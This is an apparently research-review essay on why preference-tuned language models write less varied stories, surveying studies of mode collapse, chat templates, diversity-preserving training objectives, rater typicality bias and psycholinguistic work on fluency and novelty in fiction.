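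Lanchantin and colleagues explain that when a model trains on its own output, its training data becomes less varied as the model does. A name that comes up often is also reinforced often, because it happens to be in outputs that are rewarded for having the right format. The same could happen with metaphors. If most of a model's good answers mention a river, training will repeatedly reward answers that mention a river, even if the reward model gives no extra credit for rivers.

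The original model scored 24.1%, but only 46% of its answers were valid. A smaller set of answers tends to contain fewer repeats, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. The model had been through preference tuning before the experiment, so taste could have influenced which names were common at the start, but taste can't explain why those names became more dominant.

### Theory and practice

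The mathematics describes the best possible model under an objective, but real training may stop well before reaching it. The RL-Zero models trained with no KL penalty, which in theory puts them at the greatest risk of collapse, yet they kept 93% of the base model's variety. They were also far from mastering their tasks, answering between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. More training might have reduced their variety further.

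The type of reward also mattered, and rewards that can be earned in many ways seem to reduce variety less. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for writing working programs kept 88%. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school mathematics problems. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated the model on the dominant correct method.

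In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the training method but kept the goal the same. They trained models to favor one side on questions about everyday decisions, where two reasonable answers reflect opposing cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all made that side increasingly dominant in the models' answers, including on topics absent from the training. This happened even when the original model had leaned the other way.

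Most of the preference-tuning runs used unanimous labels, so the experiment is a much harsher test than a 51% majority would be, and it concerns opinions rather than style. Still, the consistency of the signal seems to matter more than the training method, and a consistent signal can override the answers that were originally most likely. The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Further training on recognizing which answer expressed which value restored much of this ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. A model's default answers are therefore partly separate from the range of answers it can give on request, which may be why prompts can recover so much variety.

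### Chat templates

The format of a prompt can also narrow a model's output. Chatbot software wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins. The model has seen these markers throughout its tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the markers to test whether the markers themselves make the answers more alike.

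The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories. On one collection of very short stories, removing the template raised the average cosine distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items. Nearly all were about science when the template was used, but they also covered sports, health and politics when it was removed.

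One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been through SFT but not preference tuning. Its score on the same short stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when the researchers removed the template. A template can therefore narrow a model's stories before the model has been trained on any preference comparisons, although inherited taste remains a possible cause here too.

Yun and colleagues also tried two intermediate formats. One replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and the other removed them but kept the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both made the answers only slightly more varied, while the bare request gave the most varied answers. Anything resembling a chat seems to prompt the model to write like an assistant.

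Part of the difference may be spurious, because a tuned model without its template may ramble or drift off the subject, and the embeddings would count this as variety. The researchers found that models do better at mathematics and at following instructions when the format matches their training. Removing the template is therefore useful for studying a model, but users would probably not always like the results.

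These results qualify one conclusion of the Olmo study, that changes at inference time cannot repair the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues removed the models' reasoning but kept the chat format. Changing the request or the template recovers some variety, while changing how the software samples tokens appears to recover much less. In a story by a version of Qwen3.5, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found acceptable next words scattered far down the model's ranking among unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature therefore lets in nonsense along with the good alternatives. They found related problems across 14 models and conclude that the fault is in the models' probabilities rather than in any particular sampling method.

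### Changing the training data

If narrow examples cause the sameness, broader ones should reduce it. Two studies from 2026 appear at first to disagree about this. Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more SFT examples made models less varied, while Skobelev and colleagues found that more SFT examples brought models closer to the variety of human answers.

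Springer and colleagues had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model labeled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features, and the researchers calculated how evenly the labels were spread. The stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as tuned models did. This held for Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion.

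The tuned models in that comparison were the developers' official releases, which had also been through preference tuning, so the comparison can't show that SFT was responsible. The researchers' own SFT runs are better evidence. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and so did models that had seen more SFT examples. Large models are good at fitting their data, which would explain why they wrote less varied stories than small ones. If the examples cover only a few kinds of story, a model that fits them closely learns to write only those kinds.

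Skobelev and colleagues tuned four small models on many people's answers to the same survey questions and many people's solutions to the same programming problems. With enough examples, models whose output had varied less than people's and models whose output had varied more both moved toward the human level.

They also proved that this has to happen if the model learns its data well enough. Let C be the probability that two independent answers to a question are the same. Then

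|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. So if two people agree 20% of the time, two answers from the model would agree between 10% and 30% of the time. The bound applies however the model is fitted to the data, so a model that closely imitates a varied population can't be badly collapsed.

The two findings are consistent if SFT reproduces however much variety its examples contain. Survey data contain hundreds of different answers to one question, while a typical SFT set has one good answer to each of many questions, often from only a few teachers. A model trained on such a set has no direct evidence that other answers would also be acceptable. However, Skobelev and colleagues tested surveys and programs, and their bound is harder to use for fiction because nobody can collect every good story that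 a prompt might inspire.

Springer and colleagues propose a way to train on SFT answers without the model picking up their narrow range of subjects. During the original training, they add short notes on topic, field, events and characters to the front of documents, so the model learns to write a note first and then a text that fits it. The SFT examples also have notes, but the model is trained to predict only the answers. It still chooses subjects as the base model would, and learns from SFT how to write about them.

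Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much variety as models trained with standard SFT. On the stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap with its base model. This is strong evidence that the range of subjects in SFT data contributes to repetitive stories, because the method changes how the model learns that range without changing anyone's preferences. It is weaker evidence about prose, because a hundred stories about different people in different places could all have the same smooth sentences, and the eight labels would mostly not reflect that.

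*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses SFT to restore some of the base model's habits. It teaches a model to mark certain passages as creative and to write them more as a base model would. People judged the results more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. The raters evidently didn't always want the most conventional text, at least when asked about creativity. They might have answered differently if asked which text they preferred.

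A remedy can make model writing more varied without showing what narrowed it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for example, combines further training on varied creative writing with reinforcement learning, so any improvement could come from the data, the objective or both.

### Changing the objective

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the reward model unchanged but changes which answers are paired for training. In standard practice, a developer samples several answers to a prompt and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. DivPO first selects a group of high-scoring answers and a group of low-scoring ones. It then pairs the most unusual answer from the high group with the most common answer from the low group, and trains the model to prefer the first, using the ordinary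 DPO loss. Developers set the width of the groups according to how much quality they are willing to give up.

In one test, models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, and the reward model's scores fell by 6.4%. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The DivPO model used 58 different words and had the same average score.

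The improvement was smaller for full stories. With one of the wider settings, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO and scored about 2% lower. In this test, an unmodified Llama model wrote every story, and the trained models supplied only the five starting words. The result therefore shows that more varied starting words lead to more varied stories, but not that DivPO changes how a model writes.

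These results show that a reward model can support much more variety than standard training gets from it, but not that its preferences are harmless. The most successful version of DivPO measured how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, so it chose improbable winners and probable losers. Choosing this way could cancel a typicality bias, but it could also stop an unbiased objective from collapsing, so the method's success fits both explanations.

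GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards instead. Their formula gives the extra reward a rare answer needs to become as common as a popular one. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, the glacier would need an extra 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. The rewards would differ by that much if 55% of raters preferred the glacier. A slight preference for the unusual among raters would therefore undo a nine-to-one imbalance in the SFT model, and a slight preference for the familiar would make it considerably worse. The researchers apply the correction only to answers that are already good, and report more variety with no loss of quality.

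*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another option, which is to divide each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives it. Common answers then receive less reward each time they appear, and the model ends up giving answers in proportion to their original rewards. Developers no longer need the KL penalty to prevent collapse and can use it only to keep the model close to its reference model.

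Xiao and colleagues wanted a model to give answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them, so that an answer preferred by 51% of raters would appear 51% of the time. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely, which in theory removes the reference model's influence entirely. But one of the two models they trained began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average surprisal per token) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training.

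The reward model had learned only from sensible answers and couldn't reliably reject nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only to answers that the reference model considered reasonably probable. With this change, the models' choices were 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than with standard training. But it also brings back a preference for typical text, at least as a minimum standard. An objective that ignores typicality still needs a way to tell an original sentence from a meaningless one, and log-likelihood is a measure developers already have.

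Researchers have also modified DPO itself. *Narrative Flattening* mentions a 2025 method that adds terms to the loss for an answer's deviation, so that the model retains more variation. Ismayilzada and others (2025) used preference tuning to make a model more creative. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) describes three versions of their model, all trained from the same starting point on the same creativity data. One used the special creativity objective, one used ordinary DPO and one used SFT.

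All three versions use the same data, so this design could help determine how much the objective matters. If the DPO version gave less varied answers than the SFT version, the difference would have to come from how DPO uses the data.

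## The view that raters choose predictable prose because it is better

Raters may prefer predictable prose because it is better. This would be a third explanation for the loss of variety, alongside a quirk of their taste and the training itself. An editor who removes confusing sentences from every manuscript makes the manuscripts more alike, but few people would call that a bias. If raters likewise choose predictable prose because it is clearer, a reward model that learns their preference has learned part of what makes writing good.

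### Likelihood and rated quality

Very improbable text is often broken. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes with likelihood. They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue short passages, and chose 100 continuations covering a wide range of likelihoods. Crowdworkers rated each one on a five-point scale.

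Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Researchers call this drop in quality at high likelihoods the likelihood trap. For one passage, a complaint about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 made sense, and one at −23 mostly repeated the passage.

Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the trap, so the trap is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that predictable text is better. In these experiments, the text beyond the turning point had a total probability of less than 0.5%. For nearly everything GPT-2 would write by random sampling, likelier text was better on average, so a rater who preferred it would usually have been right.

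*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the turning point. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are so many mixed sequences that nobody would expect to see it. The most probable text is unnatural for a similar reason. Meister and colleagues propose that natural text has a total surprisal close to the average for text of its kind.

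They tested this on stories and news summaries written by people and by models using several sampling methods. The best-rated texts did have a total surprisal near the model's average, and the worst-rated ones were mostly too predictable. However, fewer than 5% of the texts were on the improbable side, so the study is weak evidence about whether people dislike unpredictable text.

Both studies used weak models that often wrote nonsense. In more competent writing, the relationship is much weaker and may reverse. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares surprisal with quality scores for many combinations of models and datasets. The average correlation was 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for model continuations, so less predictable text scored slightly higher. In 34% of the combinations for human text, quality rose with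 surprisal until about two standard deviations above the average, then fell. The scores came from a reward model trained on experts' choices, and ordinary raters may have different preferences.

Reviewers of scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) covers 8,005 conference papers. Papers with higher perplexity received slightly better ratings, and award winners had higher perplexity than other papers. The correlation with ratings was as low as 0.03. An unusual research topic could also raise a paper's perplexity even if its prose style is ordinary.

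Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that when people sample sets of answers from a tuned model, sets with higher average reward have lower average log-likelihood under the reference model, which is the model before tuning. This may reflect how tuning works rather than raters' taste. In the exact solution for preference tuning, an answer's log-probability under the tuned model equals its log-probability under the reference model plus its reward divided by β, minus a constant. If the sampled answers all have similar log-probabilities under the tuned model, those with higher rewards must have lower log-probabilities under the reference model. With a β of 0.1, each extra unit of reward lowers the reference log-probability by ten units. The pattern would therefore appear even if raters had a strong typicality bias. The same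 mechanism might explain part of the correlation for model continuations in the creative-writing study, though not the one for human continuations.

Good writing often contains improbable words. According to *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), people routinely choose words that fit the context precisely but rank low among a model's predictions. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) reports that people often pick words outside a model's twelve most likely predictions, and that current models still tend toward generic wording or repetitive loops.

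But it is hard to make a model use such words without making it write worse. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make a model's stories less predictable while keeping their quality above a set minimum. Their methods broke so many stories that a clean comparison was impossible. A rater would have good reason to choose a more predictable story over a broken one.

Raters may prefer likelier answers because some of the alternatives are incoherent, but that can't explain the preference when all the answers are well written. The HelpSteer estimate of typicality bias falls between these two cases, because it matched answers only on correctness, and they could still have differed in how well they were written.

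### Variety among good answers

If most of a base model's stories are bad, a tuned model that avoids them loses variety that nobody wanted. People seem to take quality into account when they judge variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers give a varied set of responses a low diversity rating if the responses are poor, unless they are told to ignore quality.

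*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured variety in a way that gives little or no credit for bad output. It compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with tuned versions on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, collecting 32 outputs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed for at least one input.

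Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did among valid programs, but wrote enough additional valid programs to produce more distinct ones overall. For example, if an SFT model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and a tuned model writes 20, 14 of them distinct, the tuned model is more repetitive but still gives the user more programs to choose from.

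Stories can't be run against test inputs, so GPT-4.1-mini rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and its Tulu 3 versions across three prompt formats.

| Stage | Quality | Variety | Quality-adjusted variety |
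|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

By this measure, the tuned models offer about twice as much useful variety as the base model, although their stories are much more alike. All of the gain came from SFT. DPO then nearly halved ordinary variety and left the adjusted score about the same. The 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with adjusted scores of 15.3, 19.4, 18.5 and 18.1.

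Shypula and colleagues report that preference tuning significantly increased the adjusted variety of stories compared with SFT, but the scores in their appendix don't show an increase for DPO. Across four pairs of models and three prompt formats, DPO raised the score in six comparisons and lowered it in six, and the average was 16.9 both before and after. These scores still support the weaker claim that the extra sameness didn't lower the average adjusted variety.

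The measure depends heavily on quality, which enters the formula twice. If both stories in a pair improve from 57 to 88 and their similarity stays the same, the pair's score rises by a factor of about 2.4, enough to hide a large loss of variety. The quality ratings also come from a preference-tuned model, which may undervalue the base model's unusual stories. The programming results don't have this problem, but they concern code rather than prose.

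### Whether ease is part of quality

Typicality bias is a preference for the more typical of two equally good texts. This definition assumes that people can judge a text's quality separately from how easy it is to process. But if beauty depends on how a reader processes a text, as Reber and colleagues propose, then the easier of two stories that differ only in ease is better, and a rater who chooses it has not made a mistake.

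The formula behind the explanation from taste can't show whether raters' preference for typical prose is a bias. It divides reward into true utility and a term for typicality, but raters' choices depend only on the total. If we counted the typicality term as part of true utility, the formula would predict the same choices and the same tuned model, but we would say that training gave people more of what they value instead of amplifying an error. Anyone who calls the preference a bias therefore needs a standard of quality other than the raters' choices.

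Some tasks supply such a standard. A rater who has to decide which of two medical answers is more accurate should ignore how smoothly they read. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research by Alter and Oppenheimer showing that ease of reading affects how good people think a message is, regardless of its substance. A rater is clearly biased if ease of reading sways their judgement of accuracy, but a parent who chooses the bedtime story that reads more smoothly is much less clearly biased.

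Critics can reply that clarity and conventionality both make a text easier to read, but only clarity serves what the writer has to say. A clearer version of "He wound his father's watch every night for a year after the funeral" would keep the watch, because that detail gives the reader most of what they learn about this particular son. The more conventional "He was devastated by the loss of his father" is perhaps easier to read, but it leaves that detail out.

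Log-likelihood can't distinguish these two kinds of improvement, since both can raise it. Information theory defines the information in a text as its total surprisal, so making a text more predictable removes information in this technical sense. But correcting a spelling mistake also removes information in this sense, and it does readers no harm.

This reply suggests a test of whether the easier version still does what the harder one did. Raters may well prefer many changes that pass it. Some readers would also prefer the plain statement of grief to the watch, and they aren't obviously wrong. Reber and colleagues' theory doesn't decide the matter, because it concerns pleasure, not aesthetic value.

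### One choice and a hundred

Even if every choice is sound, the choices together can have a bad result. Suppose a developer has two stories for each of 100 prompts. In each pair, one story ends with a reconciliation and is slightly easier to follow, while the other has a unique ending. People who each read only one pair give the reconciliation story 7.1 out of 10 for enjoyment and the other 7.0. If they always choose the story they enjoy more, all 100 winning stories end with a reconciliation.

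Now suppose each reconciliation a person has already read makes the next one 0.02 points less enjoyable. The table compares someone who reads only the winning stories with someone who reads only the losing ones.

| Stories read | Average enjoyment, winning stories | Average enjoyment, losing stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.10 | 7.00 |
| 11 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 50 | 6.61 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 6.11 | 7.00 |

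Someone who reads a story for each of the 100 prompts would be happiest if five or six of them included a reconciliation. The raters couldn't have found this out, because each saw only one pair.

Training can make the problem worse because a comparison shows which story won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how consistently one side wins. If reconciliations won 99 of the 100 comparisons, the fitted difference in reward would be the logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. If they won all 100, a larger difference would always fit the data better. The model therefore can't distinguish a tiny preference that every rater acts on from an enormous one. Real raters are less consistent, so a slightly preferred story would probably win only slightly more than half the time, but training with a weak KL penalty can amplify that small advantage too.

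Any feature that makes most individual stories slightly better could spread in the same way, whether or not it makes them easier to read. The loss falls on people who read many of the stories, such as editors and regular users of the model. If 100 people each read only one story, each of them enjoys it 0.1 points more than they would have enjoyed the alternative.

A defender of the raters can therefore say that they answered the question correctly and that the developer should have asked another question, about variety. If so, training on the raters' choices could do harm even if they chose well, and monotonous output wouldn't show that they were biased.

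### What people reward in chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues measured which features of an answer went with higher ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which people asked a question, saw answers from up to four models and rated each from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. They compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many rating points went with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

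| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | +0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.07 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Chen and colleagues had planned to measure fluency with the Flesch reading ease formula, which uses sentence and word length. Before looking at any ratings, they found that 12.9% of the answers stopped mid-sentence and that a few contained invented further dialogue or repetition. So they made coherence, defined as the absence of these defects, their main measure, and kept reading ease as an alternative for checking whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings. The coherence result supports the first argument for the raters, because it shows that people mark down broken text, but it doesn't show whether they prefer easy prose.

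The other results do not fit a simple preference for ease. Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though longer answers take more effort to read. People also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, so they may have rewarded the extra content or taken length as a sign of it. A varied vocabulary made almost no difference to ratings, although it might have lowered them if people disliked unfamiliar words. But variety of vocabulary is only a rough measure of how conventional writing is, because an answer can use many different words and still consist of stock phrases.

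These are associations. The answers came from older models and were limited in length, and most of the questions were unrelated to fiction. Adding all twelve features raised the share of rating variation explained from 19.5% to 25.6%, which leaves much of what people liked unexplained. Still, the strong association with length makes it more likely that length accounts for part of the HelpSteer estimate.

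### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test needs pairs of texts that differ in typicality but match in accuracy, coherence, relevance and length. Nik Khah and Bahreini used several controls that would help in such a test, although their judges were language models instead of people. They controlled for length and showed every pair in both orders, so that any bias toward the first story would cancel out. They also included the writing prompt when measuring surprisal. Without it, very short stories looked unpredictable just because a model can't predict how a text will begin. For example, a story with only the word "Silence" had a surprisal of 6.2 per token.

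They also checked that the judges could do the task by asking them to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but the tuned judges failed when asked which was more creative. A judge that can't recognize a scrambled story may appear to favor unpredictable writing when it is only misinterpreting the question. Human raters who skim could produce the same false result.

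Nik Khah and Bahreini could not fully hold quality fixed, because the two stories in each pair came from different stages of a model's training and so differed in more than predictability. A study might control quality better by having human writers produce two versions of the same story, one with a conventional image or ending and one with an unusual one. Separate readers could first check that both versions are coherent and convey as much as each other. Reading times and comprehension questions would show whether the conventional version is easier to read.

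Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether ease counts as part of quality. If raters stop preferring the conventional version once the texts match in coherence and content, they probably preferred it because it was better written. If they still prefer it, they like ease or familiarity for its own sake, and whether that is a bias depends on how the researchers defined quality. Having some raters read twenty similar stories before comparing the versions would show whether the preference persists after the repetition that regular users of a model experience.

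## Do readers of fiction and poetry prefer the easy and familiar?

A preference for the familiar can explain why models' stories and poems are alike only if people have that preference when they judge stories and poems. The best estimate of typicality bias comes from general questions, and people may want different things from a poem than from instructions for unblocking a sink.

### Pleasure and interest

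Some studies find that people like what is easy to process, while others find that they like novelty and complexity. Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, explain the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of liking. When people first encounter an object, they process it automatically and with little effort. They feel pleasure if this is easier than they expected, and displeasure if it is harder. Many judgements end there, but people sometimes go on to examine the object deliberately. They then feel interested if it gets easier as they work on it, confused if it stays difficult, and bored if it was easy all along.

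A greeting-card verse may please a reader at once but leave nothing to work out. A sonnet by John Donne may be unpleasant to read quickly but interesting to read slowly. Someone who compares the two for ten seconds could sincerely prefer the verse, then prefer the sonnet after spending an evening with both.

Graf and Landwehr think two things lead people to make the effort to examine an object closely. One is difficulty, which signals that the object needs more attention, whereas ease signals that they can stop. The other is how much they want to learn from the object, which varies between people and from one occasion to the next. Someone who strongly wants to learn may examine even an easy text closely, and someone who doesn't may give up on a hard one.

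Graf and Landwehr propose a theory but do not test it, and most of the experiments they draw on used pictures. In one, Silvia asked people how well they could understand complex and abstract art, then showed them polygons that ranged from simple to complex. One group picked the polygon they found most pleasing, and another picked the one they found most interesting. People who felt more able to understand art picked more complex polygons as the most interesting, but confidence did not predict which polygons people found most pleasing.

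Topolinski and others recorded activity in the muscle used for frowning while people read sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea. Others, such as "dream", "ball" and "book", had none. Participants frowned more after the unconnected sets, although they didn't know that any of the words were related. How well words fit together can therefore affect a reader's feelings before any deliberate judgement.

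When a rater says only which of two texts is better, we can't tell whether they chose it for pleasure or interest. Graf and Landwehr attribute the conflicting results in their field partly to general questions about liking, which have the same ambiguity.

### A rater and a reader

The theory suggests that raters will usually judge by pleasure. Graf and Landwehr suggest that people want to know more about an object when a mistake would be costly, as when they buy expensive furniture for their home. Raters read two answers, pick one and move on to the next pair. They don't have to live with their choice, so they probably have less reason to want to know more about a poem before choosing it.

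Readers may also notice how easy a text is to read more when they see it beside another. Graf and Landwehr describe an experiment by Dechêne and others, who flashed 40 Japanese characters too briefly for people to notice them. One group then rated 20 of these characters mixed with 20 new ones, and liked the old ones more. Another group rated only the 40 old characters, and the usual effect of exposure on liking did not appear. People seem to register ease by contrast with other things they are processing, and a pair of answers provides that contrast.

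Suppose a rater reads two poems, scores them 8 and 6 out of 10 for ease, and so comes to expect about 7. The first poem is then a point easier than expected and the second a point harder. Someone who reads only the second poem and expects a 5 finds it a point easier than expected and enjoys it. The rater and this reader could have the same taste and still react to the second poem in opposite ways.

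The theory also implies that smooth prose will lose its appeal for people who have come to expect it. If every answer a rater sees is easy to read, any preference for ease would depend on small differences between the answers.

Asking people to rate a work on several scales may counteract their preference for the easy and familiar. When researchers had people evaluate car interiors this way, they came to like only the innovative designs more. Raters who have to score a story for plot, character and style might likewise come to appreciate an unusual one. This would make detailed rating forms a better source of data about fiction than a single click, but the idea would need to be tested with stories.

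Someone who chooses a novel has hours to spend on it and often wants to learn or discover something, so interest should count for more. But people also choose books to relax after work. The theory therefore predicts that preferences depend more on why people read than on the genre. A tired reader of a detective series may want the same ease and familiarity as a hurried rater.

The theory is limited as an account of text because it covers only the aesthetic part of a judgement. That part competes with what a person thinks about an object's content, and a story has far more content than a polygon. Like the original fluency theory, the theory can also explain the result after the fact whichever of two texts readers prefer, unless researchers measure effort and interest separately.

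### A twist on a familiar phrase

Giora, Fein and colleagues (2004), in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, tested their proposal that people most enjoy a phrase with a new meaning that still brings a familiar one to mind. They call this optimal innovation. The paper's title is an example, because it makes a new point while reminding readers of "weapons of mass destruction".

The study used 30 familiar expressions and three altered versions of each. One version made a small change that kept the meaning, one introduced a twist, and one changed so much that readers would no longer recognize the original. Eighty students who were native Hebrew speakers each rated one version of every expression from 1 to 7 for familiarity and for pleasure. The examples in the table are the English ones from the paper.

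| Version | Example | Familiarity | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Body and soul | 6.79 | 3.79 |
| Small change | Bodies and souls | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Twist | Body and sole | 4.04 | 5.31 |
| Unrecognizable | Bobby and Saul | 2.02 | 2.56 |

The original phrase came a distant second to the twist on it, so people did not simply prefer the familiar. Among the other phrases, though, pleasure rose with familiarity, and people liked a novel phrase more than the conventional one only when the novelty had a point. Raters who supply preference data can only choose among the answers a model writes. If its unusual answers are mostly changes without a point, like "Bobby and Saul", raters will favor the conventional ones even if they would love a good twist.

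The low score for the unrecognizable phrases may have little to do with novelty. "Bobby and Saul" is a pair of names, and a reader who sees it alone has nothing to understand. A fairer comparison would include new phrases that mean something without reminding readers of an old one.

In another experiment, Giora and colleagues kept the phrase the same and changed what followed it. For example, "You don't know your right from left?" introduced an advertisement for either a general reference book or a guide to Israel's political factions. The guide gives the idiom a new meaning, and items with this kind of ending scored 4.74 for pleasure, compared with 3.47 for items that kept the usual meaning. Since the phrase was the same, the difference came from whether the ending gave it a new meaning.

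The researchers then timed 30 graduate students as they read the second sentence of such pairs, and asked how much they enjoyed each pair. The second sentence was always the same, but the first was either an idiom that the second reinterpreted, a plain introduction, or an unrelated sentence.

| First sentence | Time on second sentence | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom with a new meaning | 2.89 seconds | 4.09 |
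| Plain introduction | 2.51 seconds | 2.77 |
| Unrelated | 3.11 seconds | 1.57 |

Readers needed extra time for both the twist and the nonsense, but they liked the twist most and the nonsense least. Graf and Landwehr's theory predicts this if the twist becomes clear with effort and the nonsense doesn't. The result also shows that a quick judgement doesn't always favor the easiest text. The twist added less than half a second to reading time, so even a hurried rater has time for it. Readers need much more patience for a story whose unusual structure only makes sense on the last page.

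Ratings also depend on which question raters are asked. Before a further experiment on metaphors, Giora and colleagues had 60 students rate how naturally certain phrases fitted their context. In one passage, a woman hates looking in the mirror in the morning and seeing "a geometrical abstract painting". Novel metaphors like this scored 3.78 out of 7 for fit, while the same words used literally, about a picture for a living room, scored 5.77. The researchers still predicted that the metaphors would give more pleasure, and they report that the experiment supported their hypothesis. A developer who asks raters which answer is more coherent could therefore penalize a phrase that the same raters would enjoy.

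Puns may be a special case. Errington, Thye and Mirman (2022), in *Difficulty and pleasure in the comprehension of verb-based metaphor sentences*, point out that most of Giora's examples are puns, which introduce a completely new subject. Writers more often freshen a familiar metaphor without changing its subject. To test such changes, Errington and colleagues took 62 common metaphors, such as "I grasp the meaning", and altered each one moderately or excessively, either by replacing the verb ("I brush the meaning", "I tickle the meaning") or by extending the image ("I grasp the meaning and shake it vigorously", "I grasp the meaning and swing on it").

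The researchers expected people to enjoy the moderate versions most, but only the extended metaphors had the expected effect on pleasure. The new verbs did not. The extended sentences had 9 to 14 words instead of 4 to 6, so they also gave readers more to enjoy, which complicates comparison with the originals. The verb result may matter more for model writing. Replacing a stock verb with a fresher one is the kind of small choice that distinguishes one writer's prose from another's, but it may give a rater little reason to prefer the less conventional sentence.

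### Striking language in stories

Miall and Kuiken (1994), in *Foregrounding, Defamiliarization, and Affect*, studied unusual language in complete literary stories rather than in isolated experimental phrases. Critics call language foregrounded when it draws attention to itself through sound, grammar or meaning. The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued in 1917 that art uses such language to make familiar things strange, and that the difficulty is part of art's purpose because it prolongs the act of perceiving them.

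One of the stories describes a garden path called the Dark Walk as "a lofty midnight tunnel of smooth, sinewy branches." Readers called the passage beautiful, mentioned a sense of foreboding, or said the place seemed otherworldly. Miall and Kuiken propose that such language first catches readers' attention, then slows them down long enough for feelings to develop, and that these feelings help them interpret the passage.

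Researchers ran four studies using three short stories, which they divided into 77 to 86 segments each. Three judges identified the foregrounded features in every segment. The researchers timed readers as they went through a story one segment at a time, and readers also rated the segments. In all four studies, segments with more foregrounding took longer to read, struck readers more and aroused more feeling.

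This is evidence against using slow reading as a sign of dislike. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because readers can find a passage striking without choosing to read more like it. The studies also relied on differences within each story, and authors tend to save their most elaborate language for important moments, so some of the feeling could have come from the events in the story.

An earlier study by Hunt and Vipond partly answers that objection. They rewrote the unusual phrases in a short story in more neutral language, keeping the events the same. Readers were more likely to say that a phrase had struck them when they saw the original. Hunt and Vipond didn't ask which version readers preferred, which would have made the study close to a test of typicality bias in fiction. The author's phrases may also have been better than the replacements.

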